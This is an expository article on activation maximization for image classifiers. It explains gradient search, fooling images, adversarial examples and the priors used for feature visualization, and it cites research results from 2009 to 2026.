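# Activation maximization with and without natural-image priors

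## What activation maximization is and why its results need explaining

Activation maximization is a way of studying a trained neural network by searching for the input that makes one chosen part of it respond as strongly as possible. For a network that processes images, the result is a synthetic picture. Using such pictures to explain what the chosen part responds to is called feature visualization. The idea behind activation maximization comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, treat activation maximization as the same search for a preferred stimulus, applied to artificial neurons.

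On its own, activation maximization tends to produce an image close to coloured static, which the network may still classify as, for example, a lion with near certainty. If the procedure also favours images that resemble photographs (a natural-image prior), the same network yields pictures in which people can make out the object. Researchers disagree about which of the two images, if either, shows what the network has learned.

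### From pixels to probabilities

Most of the experiments use image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes such as "gorilla" and "bell pepper". A classifier receives each photograph as a grid of numbers. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) examines a near copy of the well-known network AlexNet. This network takes an image of 227 by 227 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 154,587 numbers in total.

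These numbers pass through a stack of layers, which *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018) explains step by step. A convolutional layer holds filters, which are small grids of weights. The network multiplies a filter's weights by the values in one small patch of the image, adds up the products, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. It repeats this at every position, so each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to those maps, and pooling layers in between shrink them. Early layers respond to edges and blobs of colour, and later layers respond to shapes and parts of objects.

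A unit is any single number a neural network computes. A channel is a map of units that all apply the same detector, each at a different position. The fifth convolutional layer of Yosinski and colleagues' network has 256 channels of 13 by 13 units each. Channel 151 in that layer responded to the faces of people, lions and a cat, although ImageNet has no class for faces.

The last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits S into probabilities that sum to one:

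P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

Training compares these probabilities with the correct labels and adjusts the weights (about 60 million in AlexNet) in many small steps that reduce the error.

### The search

Activation maximization begins after training has ended. Write a(x) for the activation of the chosen unit when the network receives image x, and R(x) for a penalty that is large for images the experimenter wants to avoid. The aim is to find

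x* = argmax_x [a(x) − R(x)]

Without the penalty, the search repeats one update:

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

The gradient ∂a/∂x gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the activation would change if that value rose slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used in training, computes the whole gradient in one pass. The step size η sets how far the image moves. With a penalty in place, each step also subtracts a multiple of ∂R/∂x. The starting image is usually random noise, and the search stops after a set number of steps, such as 1,000 in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) or 2,560 in *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017). Only the image changes during the search, whereas training adjusts the network's weights and keeps the images fixed.

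A unit in the first layer is the simplest case. Before the cut-off at zero, its activation is a weighted sum, a(x) = w·x + b, so the gradient is w for every image. Without a penalty, the search keeps adding w and the pixel values grow without limit. With the penalty R(x) = λ‖x‖², which discourages large pixel values, the search converges to x = w/(2λ). This image is a picture of the unit's own weights, and the penalty affects only its contrast. Deeper in the network, the gradient changes with the image and the activation has many separate peaks, so a penalty can also affect which peak the search climbs.

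It also matters whether one maximizes a class's logit or its softmax probability. If a class has a logit of 2 and the other 999 logits are 0, its probability is about 0.7%. Lowering the others to −10 raises the probability to 99.4% without changing the class's own logit. For this reason Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximized the logit, and most later work did the same. But an image that raises the logit for "hartebeest" will probably raise the logit for "impala" as well. Nguyen and colleagues (2019) suspect that the softmax probability did badly mainly because it is hard to optimize, and they prefer its logarithm.

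### Four places for a prior

That preference comes from a probabilistic reading of the objective. If R(x) is the negative logarithm of p(x), the probability of encountering image x in the world, then maximizing log p(class | x) − R(x) means looking for an image typical of both the world and the class. Leaving R out treats all images, including static, as equally likely. The penalty λ‖x‖² corresponds to a bell curve centred on the average image, which is a very crude description of photographs.

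A penalty is the most direct way to bring in a prior. Another is a correction at each step. Yosinski and colleagues replaced the update with

x ← r(x + η · ∂a/∂x)

where r is an operation, such as a slight blur, that returns a somewhat more regular version of the image. This form is more general than a penalty, because r need not be the gradient of any function R.

The prior can also come from how the image is represented. Instead of pixels, the search can adjust the strengths z of waves of different frequencies, with x = F⁻¹(z), where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform. This changes the direction of steepest ascent, so the search may reach a different peak, even though the possible images and the peaks themselves stay the same. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether their version only speeds up the search or also acts as a regularizer, but it still seemed to reduce fine-grained noise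 when they removed all other restraints on the image.

Finally, the search can run through a separate generator network G, trained beforehand to turn a short code h into a realistic image:

h* = argmax_h [a(G(h)) − R(h)]

In the version Nguyen and colleagues (2019) describe, the code has 4,096 numbers, and the search can reach only images that G can generate.

Their survey shows how these choices change the images that activate a single output unit, "bell pepper", in a close relative of AlexNet. Starting from random pixels and following the gradient alone, the search produced a fine-grained, oddly coloured texture that no person would recognise as a bell pepper, though the network classified it as one. With hand-made priors, the search produced pieces of shiny green pepper, often several of them scattered over the frame. With the generator, the images had more natural colours and were more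 coherent.

### From digit patches to photographs

In *Inversion of multilayer nets*, Linden and Kindermann (1989) iteratively computed inputs that would produce a chosen output, and noted that the result depends on the starting point. The term "activation maximization" came later, from Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They worked with networks trained without labels on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. After every step they rescaled the image to the average norm of the training examples, so even the original version mildly constrained it. To their surprise, nine random starts mostly led to roughly the same pattern. This agreement broke down on 20-by-20-pixel patches, and they suspected that the method had worked because their data were simple.

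Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a full ImageNet classifier, starting from a blank image and using the penalty λ‖x‖². Their class visualizations, meaning images optimized for an output unit, contained discernible parts of objects but looked nothing like photographs. A year later, in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced unrecognisable images, which they called fooling images, that networks classified with more than 99% confidence.

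The work of 2015 largely responded to that noise. Yosinski and colleagues combined several regularizers. At Google, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) reported in *Inceptionism* that optimizing noise towards "banana" works poorly by itself but much better when neighbouring pixels are constrained to be correlated, as they are in photographs. In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) put activation maximization and the reconstruction of images from a network's internal responses into one regularized framework. All three groups aimed to produce a natural-looking image with some notable effect on the network.

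The objective has changed little since then, but researchers now apply it to more kinds of targets. *SALVE* (2025) applies it, with penalties and random image transformations, to features found by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses activations as a set of more separable concepts. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies it to directions that stand for concepts such as "car" and reports that naive optimization still often produces fine-grained artifacts. In *Structured Visual Landscape*, Zhao and Wang (2026) generate preferred images for both artificial units and regions of the human visual cortex, using learned image models instead of a step-by-step search for each image.

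### Three explanations

The contrast between static and peppers admits at least three explanations, and more than one may be true of the same network.

The images may be unrecognisable because the network never learned the whole object. Training rewards a classifier for telling classes apart, and a jaguar's spots may be enough for that without its four legs. Nguyen and colleagues (2014) found that repeating a feature across an image tends to raise the network's confidence, and inferred that networks learn local and mid-level features more than overall structure. If so, the unrecognisable image is a fairly accurate picture of what the network learned, and a prior that assembles the pieces into an animal makes the network seem to have learned more than it did. Yosinski and colleagues doubted this. Their priors were simple and local, yet some of their images, such as those of beetles, had structure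 spanning more than 100 pixels, and they concluded that the weights encode the spots and to some extent the legs too. The scattered peppers could mean that the network has no representation of a whole pepper, but they could also result from the search, since adding another patch of skin is easier than arranging a whole vegetable when pixels are altered one by one.

Another possibility is that the search left the range of images where the network's training applies. Training fixes the network's responses to photographs, which are a tiny part of the space of possible images. The classifier must still return an answer for every other image, and the region it labels "lion" may be far larger than the area that pictures of lions fill. This was the leading hypothesis of Nguyen and colleagues (2014) for their own fooling images, alongside their inference about local features. Zhu and Cangelosi likewise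 place the results of unconstrained pixel search far outside the range of natural images. If this explanation is right, a network could have learned to recognize lions well and still respond strongly to static, and a prior is a legitimate way to keep the search where the responses are meaningful. Some fooling images do not fit this explanation well. One that networks classify as a starfish has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, so it is not wholly unrelated to the class.

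The content of the recognisable pictures may come from the prior. Olah and colleagues concede that learned priors give the most photorealistic results but may leave it unclear what the model contributed. Weaker priors also affect the images. Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of regularizer settings and kept four, which gave four styles of image for the "gorilla" unit, some smooth, some full of fine detail and some reduced to sparse outlines. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a general trade-off in which pushing for activation can drive an image towards noise, while pushing for naturalness gives generic images that do not reflect the feature under study.

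There is some evidence that the generator does not simply impose the ordinary look of photographs. Nguyen and colleagues (2019) describe using a generator to visualize a classifier trained on photographs with swapped colour channels, and the pictures came out in the swapped colours. However, colour is a much simpler property than the shape of an animal, and the same survey still lists as an open problem how to tell whether a feature comes from the prior, the network or both.

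## Optimization with no image prior

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that a classifier would label with high confidence, hoping that the results would look like the labelled objects. Instead they got fooling images, which looked like abstract patterns and static. Their experiments remain the usual example of activation maximization without a natural-image prior, although one of their three search methods contained a weak prior.

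### The experiments of 2014

They tested two classifiers. AlexNet was trained on ImageNet, and its top-scoring label was wrong for 42.6% of test photographs. LeNet, a much smaller convolutional network, was trained on MNIST, a set of 60,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. It misclassified 0.94% of test digits.

Most of the searches used an evolutionary algorithm, MAP-Elites, instead of the gradient. It alters images at random and keeps the alterations that raise a score, in this case the softmax probability of a class. MAP-Elites stores the best image found so far for every class. At each step it picks one of these images, alters it, runs the result through the classifier, and stores the new image for any class in which it scores higher than the current best, even if the original image was stored for a different class.

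They encoded the images in two ways. The direct encoding stored one number per pixel for grey images and three for colour images. The numbers began as random noise, and each initially had a 10% chance of changing in a given mutation, a rate that halved every 1,000 generations. The indirect encoding used a compositional pattern-producing network, a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Because the same network draws every pixel, a single mutation can change the whole picture in a coordinated way. Some of its nodes apply a sine, which repeats a pattern across the image, or a bell curve, which makes one half mirror the other.

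Within 50 generations, each run of the direct search had found, for every digit, an image that LeNet classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. All of these images looked like static. The pattern-producing networks reached the same confidence in only a few generations. Their images had more strokes and bars but were no easier to recognize as digits.

The direct search made slower progress on ImageNet, where the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59% after 20,000 generations. For 45 classes, however, it had found static that AlexNet classified with at least 99% confidence. The pattern-producing networks reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Nguyen and colleagues also used gradient ascent on the softmax probability, starting from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise. This produced mostly unrecognisable images at 99.99% confidence. Adding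 a penalty on large pixel values made the images somewhat more recognisable, at slightly lower confidence.

*Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* gives AlexNet's confidence on real photographs for comparison. The median was 60.3% across 50,000 photographs, 86.7% for those AlexNet classified correctly and 33.7% for the rest. The evolved patterns therefore scored about as high as photographs it classified correctly.

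Dogs and cats were among the hardest classes to produce fooling images for. Nguyen and colleagues offered two possible explanations, both based on the many breeds in ImageNet. The network may have overfitted less on dogs and cats because it had more training images of them. Or the softmax may be responsible, since a high probability for "Japanese spaniel" requires an image that scores high for that breed and low for every similar one.

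### The prior in the pattern-producing networks

The encoding that did best on ImageNet, a pattern-producing network, produces smooth, symmetrical or repeating images easily and static only with difficulty. Photographs share some of that regularity, so the encoding acts as a weak natural-image prior through the way it represents the image.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the geometric structure of the fooling images came from this prior, and that such structure does not make an image especially likely to fool a network. They gave 10,000 samples of random noise, without any search, to a network trained on MNIST. It assigned more than 50% probability to some digit for 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8%. However, MNIST pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and about two thirds of the noise values fall outside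 that range, so a screen could not display these inputs as images. The network also assigned the noise to few classes, labelling 45.3% of its false positives as 5 and none as 8. To reach a chosen class, they added one step along the gradient to the noise. This succeeded 75.3% of the time on average with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

The weak prior still allowed recognisable pictures. On Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked, the same encoding had produced pictures that people named as objects, and the ImageNet classifier often gave them a related label. The evolutionary search could in principle have found such pictures, but its score gave them no advantage. The prior seems to have made the search more efficient. With it, the search reached a far higher median score than with the direct encoding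 in a quarter of the generations, probably because coordinated changes to many pixels are more useful than scattered ones.

Many of the evolved images repeat one element, which sine nodes in the pattern-producing network tend to cause anyway. To test whether repetition also raised the classifier's confidence, Nguyen and colleagues removed the extra copies by hand. Confidence fell slightly in many images, so the repetition was more than a by-product of the encoding, but the remaining copies accounted for most of the confidence. Simonyan and colleagues had seen similar repetition, such as several fox ears in one image, when they used gradient ascent on pixels without a pattern-producing network.

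They also tested whether images that fool one network fool another, using only images from the pattern-producing encoding. Two ImageNet networks with the same design but different random starting weights gave the same top label to an average of 64.4% of the images, compared with about 0.1% expected by chance for 1,000 classes. Agreement was lower between different designs. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, a deeper network, and GoogLeNet gave the same label to 17.3% of those evolved for AlexNet. High confidence transferred much less well. Even two networks of the same design both assigned at least 99% confidence to the same label for only 6.1% of the images. So the images exploit something that different networks learn from the same photographs, and also something peculiar to the network used in the search.

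Averaging the scores of three networks of different designs gave limited protection. After 4,000 generations, optimization still produced images with at least 90% mean confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

### Why the search ends in noise

Much of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of 150,528 inputs, the number of values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each weight is +0.01 or −0.01, with the signs scattered at random, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. The smallest change that an ordinary image file can record is then 1/255. Raise every input that has a positive weight by 1/255, and lower every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Every one of these changes pushes the activation up, and together they add

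150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If the whole image is instead brightened by 1/255, the positive and negative weights almost cancel. With random signs, their sum is typically about 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 3.9, so the activation changes by about 3.9/255 ≈ 0.015. The speckled pattern, which a person could not see, changes it nearly 400 times as much. Turning the image from entirely black to entirely white would change the activation by only about 3.9.

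If this unit were the logit for one of 1,000 classes, and all the logits started equal and the others did not change, the speckled change would raise the class's probability from 0.1% to about 27%. Doubling the change would raise it to about 99%.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the general form of the argument. If the largest allowed change per input is ε, the average size of a weight is m and the number of inputs is n, the activation can grow by εmn. Adding inputs therefore increases the effect without making the change more visible. They used this to explain adversarial examples, which are photographs altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change the classifier's answer. They proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, a property that makes them easy to train. The same reasoning applies to fooling images, where the search doesn't have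 to stay close to a photograph and can make larger changes.

A deep network is not a single weighted sum, and there is evidence against the linear account of adversarial examples. A ReLU network, whose units replace negative sums with zero, computes a linear function plus a constant within each of many regions of image space, and switches to a different one wherever a unit turns on or off. If near-linearity explained adversarial examples exactly, a photograph and its altered version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that the network is markedly less linear along the direction of the alteration than along a random direction. This rules out the simplest version of the account, but a looser version may survive, in which most of the small gains still add up while the slope changes often. Goodfellow and colleagues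 had found that the logits of a network trained on MNIST followed long straight segments as the alteration grew.

The gradient itself also contains high-frequency patterns. Many convolutional layers have a stride greater than one, meaning that their filters move more than one pixel at a time. A filter three pixels wide with a stride of two covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so it covers pixel 3 twice and pixel 4 only once. During backpropagation, each filter position contributes to the gradient at every pixel it covered, so pixel 3 receives twice as many contributions as pixel 4. In two dimensions the ratio reaches four to one. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, traced checkerboard patterns in the gradient to this unevenness. They attributed a less regular pattern to max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small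 patch, so only one position in the patch receives any gradient.

Their demonstration used DeepDream, a program that amplifies whatever a layer responds to in an image. The artifacts were severe when DeepDream applied the network at the same position throughout, but parts of the checkerboard cancelled out when it shifted the position at every step. *Feature Visualization* also treats strided convolution and pooling as an important source of the noise, though it does not claim a full understanding of the causes.

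Yosinski and colleagues suggested that the network's weights may contribute to the excess fine detail. Photographs have much more contrast at coarse scales than at fine ones. In the first layer of their networks, the five edge filters tuned to the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90 on ImageNet photographs, compared with 5.4 for the five tuned to the finest. A second-layer unit that draws on both may need larger weights on the fine filters to compensate. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the same weights, so the search would add too much fine detail. They called this a tentative hypothesis. If it is right, the weights suit photographs well but lead to excess fine detail when nothing limits how much the search can add.

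Distorted gradients cannot be the whole explanation, because the evolutionary search found static that fooled both classifiers without computing a gradient. The uneven overlap could still have contributed to that result, because it makes the output depend more on some pixels than on their neighbours, whatever the search method.

### Logit or softmax

All three searches maximized the softmax probability, and this choice may also have affected the images. Writing P_c for the probability of the target class and S_k for the logit of class k, the gradient of the probability is

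∂P_c/∂x = P_c · (∂S_c/∂x − Σ_k P_k · ∂S_k/∂x)

The factor P_c makes the gradient tiny at the start, when the probability may be about 0.001. This is one reason the softmax can be hard to optimize, and taking the logarithm of the probability removes the factor. The sum inside the brackets subtracts the directions that raise the scores of the classes the network currently considers probable, so features the target shares with those classes count for little. For a breed of dog, fur and four legs largely cancel out, and the search concentrates on what distinguishes that breed from the others.

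*Feature Visualization* reports that maximizing logits gives better-looking images than maximizing probabilities. An objective equivalent to the probability but designed to be easier to optimize did no better than the raw probability. This counts somewhat against the view that difficulty of optimization is the main problem, although the evidence is only anecdotal. The paper adds that the probability can be a principled objective when combined with a strong learned prior.

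The softmax cannot be the root cause of the noise, because high-frequency patterns also dominate the results of unconstrained searches for images that activate hidden units, which involve no softmax. If such a search runs long enough, some of what the unit detects tends to appear among the noise.

### A model of labels and a model of images

Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis was that classifiers assign oversized regions of image space to classes. They attributed this to classifiers learning p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an image x. An image far inside a region's boundary can receive a label with near certainty while resembling nothing in the training set. A generative model represents the joint probability p(y, x), so it would also provide p(x), the probability of the image. One could then discount a confident label on an image with a very low p(x). The generative models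 of 2014 did not scale well to images as large as ImageNet's, so Nguyen and colleagues could not test the proposal.

Their own images complicate this explanation. Besides the starfish colours, the evolved baseball has red stitching on a white ground and the remote control has a grid of buttons. LeNet's evolved 1s tend to contain vertical bars, and its 2s a horizontal bar in the lower half. Within one run of evolution, three kinds of lizard ended up with similar images, and so did three kinds of small fluffy dog. If the "baseball" region were merely large, one would expect the search to enter it at an arbitrary point. Nguyen and colleagues reasoned that evolution needs to produce only features that distinguish a class, not all its typical ones. This fits the cues they found, but it means that the region's excessive size is only part of the explanation, because at least with the pattern-producing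 encoding, the search often entered the region through features connected with the class.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could guess the labels AlexNet gave to such images. They showed 48 of the images made with pattern-producing networks to 200 people, who chose between AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from the other images. The participants picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. In another experiment, people matched class names to eight images of static and did better than chance on all eight.

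Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed these data and found the agreement much weaker than it had seemed. When people could choose among all 48 labels, they agreed with AlexNet on about 10% of the images, against 2% by chance, and none of the 335 participants agreed on half or more. A few images, such as a chain-link fence, looked like the object, but agreement on 21 of the 48 was at or below chance. The team then ran a new test with ten images and four labels for each, in which the wrong labels shared an obvious feature with the image. For a bright orange curve that the network classified as a volcano, the wrong labels were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement was 28.5%, against 25% by chance, but it rose to 49.8% when the wrong labels were random.

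People can therefore use the colours and curves in these images to rule out unrelated classes, but rarely to name the right one. Given the same images, the network assigned more than 99% probability to one class out of 1,000, which is more confidence than these cues justify.

A stronger objection is that some classifiers learn only p(y|x) and yet avoid the problem. An RBF network gives each class a score that fades as the input gets farther from stored points. Goodfellow and colleagues found that an RBF network made no errors on the random noise that had fooled their other network. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that an RBF network's predicted probabilities approach an even split between the classes as the input moves away from the data.

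For ReLU networks they proved the opposite. For almost any input x, the scaled inputs αx all lie in one linear region once α is large enough, so each logit has the form α·v_k + a_k, where v_k and a_k are constants. Under a mild condition on the weights, one class has the steepest slope, its lead over the others grows linearly with α, and its softmax probability tends to 1. As Hein and colleagues point out, the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded. It does suggest that the confidence arises because training leaves p(y|x) undetermined far from the photographs, where a network made of linear pieces simply extends its slopes. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a specially built extra class can prevent this high confidence, since it comes to dominate the original classes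 as the input moves away from the data.

A model of p(x) would not necessarily solve the problem either. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a generative model that classified MNIST digits with an error of 0.88%, and small worst-case changes to the inputs raised its error to 97.5%. Hein and colleagues cite reports that generative models can assign high probability to inputs quite unlike their training data.

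*Generative Modeling of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dai, Lu and Wu, 2014) derives a distribution over images from an ordinary classifier. It defines the probability of an image x for class y as proportional to exp(S_y(x)) · q(x), where q is a reference distribution that the experimenter must supply. Dai, Lu and Wu used white noise for q and drew samples for AlexNet's "starfish" class. With this choice, the most probable image maximizes S_y(x) − ‖x‖²/(2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, so finding it is activation maximization with a penalty on large pixel values. A different q would give different images from the same weights, so the classifier alone does not determine what a typical starfish looks like.

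### Newer networks

The median confidence of 21.59% in the 2014 experiments left some doubt about how easily static fools a network trained on ImageNet. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated both evolutionary searches on AlexNet and two later classifiers, the 50-layer convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, here 16 by 16 pixels, and learns how to combine information across them. The original settings allowed about 2,000 trials per class for the pattern-producing networks and 8,000 for direct pixels, and the extended settings allowed 50,000 for each.

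SPOOF is a simpler method, also run for 50,000 trials per class. It starts from a black image. In each trial, it changes one randomly chosen colour value of one pixel to a new random value, and keeps the change if the probability of the target class rises. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 classes.

| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern-producing networks, original budget | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
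| Pattern-producing networks, extended budget | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| Direct pixels, original budget | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Direct pixels, extended budget | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| SPOOF | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

The low figure for static in 2014 was largely due to the limited number of trials. With about six times as many trials per class, optimizing pixels directly did slightly better on AlexNet than using pattern-producing networks. The weak prior of those networks shortened the search but wasn't necessary.

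ViT-B/16 was the easiest of the three to fool with unstructured pixels. It has no max pooling and its patches do not overlap, so static can evidently fool a network that also lacks the uneven overlap that produces checkerboard gradients. ResNet-50 was the most resistant to both evolutionary searches, so resistance did not simply rise or fall with the age of the design.

SPOOF needed to change only 1.25% to 3.62% of the pixels, which leaves a nearly black image with scattered dots and no obvious class cue. It was less effective on some classes, which pulled the mean confidence on ResNet-50 down to 79.53%, well below the median. All three designs date from 2020 or earlier, and the results may not extend to the larger vision systems used in 2026.

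### Retraining, and the limits of the method

Nguyen and colleagues tried to make networks harder to fool by training them on fooling images labelled as a separate class. They did this on LeNet for 15 rounds, each time adding newly evolved images to an eleventh class, but evolution still found unrecognisable images that the last network classified with a median confidence of 99.15%. The method worked better on ImageNet, where they put 9,000 evolved images into a 1,001st class and trained a second network on the enlarged set. The median confidence of newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The second network also assigned 45 of 70 Picbreeder images to the new class, although it had never seen any like them. It had apparently learned to recognise visual features that the encoding produces and photographs lack.

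Gupta and colleagues found less protection when they retrained only the last layer of each network. SPOOF recovered a median of at least 97% on all three, and the pattern-producing networks still reached 60% to 84%. Direct pixels failed only against ResNet-50, where the median dropped from 79.51% to 2.60%. The frozen layers may explain part of the difference from 2014, because they could not learn new features for telling the fooling images apart.

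These searches can show that there is an image a network labels in a certain way. One example is enough, and there are now thousands, for networks of several designs. The searches cannot show how the network treats photographs, because they keep only the highest-scoring images and never have to test a photograph. After retraining, the ImageNet network's responses to evolved patterns had changed almost completely, but its error on the original test photographs was still 42.6%.

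## Hand-made priors: penalties, small transformations and Fourier coordinates

To explain units with activation maximization, researchers had to keep the search from producing images that look like static. They first used simple rules about images in general, such as that neighbouring pixels should have similar values. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues order the remedies by how tightly they restrict the image. The range runs from an unrestricted search to a search through a dataset for highly activating photographs. Between these, from weak to strong, are penalties on fine detail, transformation robustness and learned models of photographs.

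Weak restrictions allow images that have little to do with how the network normally works. Strong ones produce realistic images, but these can mislead because things that occur together in photographs also appear together in the result. A photograph that activates a beak detector will usually contain feathers too, and the photograph alone is not enough to tell whether the detector also responds to feathers.

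### Penalties on brightness and roughness

The penalty of Simonyan and colleagues, R(x) = λ‖x‖², adds up the squares of all pixel values. Its gradient is 2λx, so each step of the search becomes

x ← (1 − 2λη) · x + η · ∂a/∂x

An L2 penalty shrinks all pixels by the same proportion at every step, so a pixel stays bright only if the gradient keeps pushing it up. Yosinski and colleagues, who called this shrinking "decay", observed that it tends to stop a few extreme pixels from dominating the image. But the penalty doesn't depend on where the bright pixels are. Shuffling a photograph's pixels into static leaves the sum of their squares unchanged, so the penalty is the same for both images.

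Mahendran and Vedaldi used two penalties, one for brightness and one for roughness. The brightness penalty, or α-norm, for an image of H by W pixels is

N_α(x) = (1/HW) · Σ_p (‖x_p‖ / B)^α

where x_p is the colour of pixel p, measured from the average colour, and B is the typical size of such a colour. They set α to 6. A pixel of typical size then adds 1 to the sum, one of half that size adds 1/64, and one of twice that size adds 64. Ordinary pixels can therefore vary almost freely, while extreme ones become very costly. Mahendran and Vedaldi also forbade any pixel larger than 2B, but without the penalty the pixels still tended to saturate. Limits of this kind matter most in networks without normalization layers, which rescale activations, because there a brighter image raises the activation in proportion.

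The roughness penalty is a form of total variation:

R_TV(x) = (1/HW) · Σ ((d_right² + d_down²) / V²)^(β/2)

Here d_right and d_down are the differences between a pixel and its neighbours to the right and below, V is a typical size for such differences, and the sum runs over all pixels and colours. The exponent β determines how the penalty affects edges. For example, a row of four pixels can go from 0 to 1 with a sharp edge, 0, 0, 1, 1, which contains one difference of 1, or with a ramp, 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1, which contains three differences of ⅓. With β = 1, the standard total variation, the penalty is 1 for both. With β = 2, it is still 1 for the edge but only ⅓ for the ramp, so the penalty blurs edges.

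Mahendran and Vedaldi chose β = 2 despite the blur, because β = 1 produced isolated spikes when they reconstructed photographs from a layer's activations. A value below 1 would have better matched the differences between neighbouring pixels in real photographs, but it would have made the spikes worse.

They then maximized a(x)/Z − N_α(x) − R_TV(x), where Z depends on the largest activation the unit reached on ImageNet's validation photographs and on the size of the image region that can affect the unit. This scaling gives the three terms comparable values, so one set of parameters worked for units in very different networks.

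### A row of four pixels

A small invented example shows what a roughness penalty can and cannot do. A unit sees a row of four pixels. The stripes 0, 1, 0, 1 give it an activation of 2.0, and the edge 0, 0, 1, 1 gives it 1.5. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between neighbours, which comes to 3 for the stripes and 1 for the edge. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the totals are

stripes: 2.0 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5

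edge: 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.0

Without the penalty the search would prefer the stripes. With it the edge wins, and it would do so at any weight above 0.25.

If the stripes were one of the meaningless patterns that unconstrained search tends to find, the penalty has removed a misleading picture. But suppose the unit really detects fine stripes, and photographs of woven cloth regularly raise its activation to 2.0. The numbers would be the same, so the edge would still score higher, and anyone looking at the result would conclude that the unit detects edges. At this weight, the search would produce stripes only if their activation were above 2.5.

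The penalty does not distinguish the two cases because it depends only on the image. *Feature Visualization* similarly notes that smoothing in general suppresses real edges along with noise.

### Blurring and clipping

Yosinski and colleagues corrected the image between gradient steps instead of adding a penalty. Besides decay, they used a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. A blur with a standard deviation of one pixel keeps about 95% of a wave that repeats every 20 pixels, but only about 1% of a pattern that alternates every pixel, so it acts as a decay that grows stronger with frequency. To save computation, they blurred only on every fourth step. A bilateral filter, which averages a pixel mainly with neighbours of similar colour, preserves edges slightly better.

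Decay and blurring still leave some value in nearly every pixel, because almost any pixel can raise the activation a little. Yosinski and colleagues wanted to show only the main object, so they also set some pixels to zero. One version removed the pixels with the smallest values. The other removed those that contributed least to the activation, which they estimated for each pixel as

|Σ_colours x · ∂a/∂x|

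This approximates how much the activation would change if the pixel became zero. Measuring the change exactly would require running the network once for each of the 51,529 pixels.

Each correction helped on its own, but too much decay made the search fail and too much clipping made the images harder to read. They chose four combinations by eye and liked one best for its smooth, coarse patterns. It used a blur of width 1.0, a decay of 0.0001 and no clipping. Another used no blur and a decay of 0.3, which shrank the pixel values by 30% at every step, and produced fine detail. A third set half of the pixels to zero and left a few separate regions.

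### Small transformations

Transformation robustness leaves the image itself alone and asks that its effect on the unit survive small changes:

x* = argmax_x { E_τ[a(τ(x))] − R(x) }

Here τ is a random shift, rotation or change of scale, and E_τ is the average over all such changes. Each step approximates this average by drawing one τ and following the gradient of a(τ(x)), and the differences between draws average out over many steps.

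Mordvintsev and colleagues introduced random shifts of the image, or jitter, in 2015. Mahendran and Vedaldi adopted jitter, with shifts of up to about seven pixels for AlexNet's output units, and it made the structures in their "tree frog" image larger and crisper. They thought the shifts compensated for the uneven gradients that strided layers produce. But the benefit may depend on the rest of the method. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune minimized total variation in a different way and judged that the images were as good without jitter as with it.

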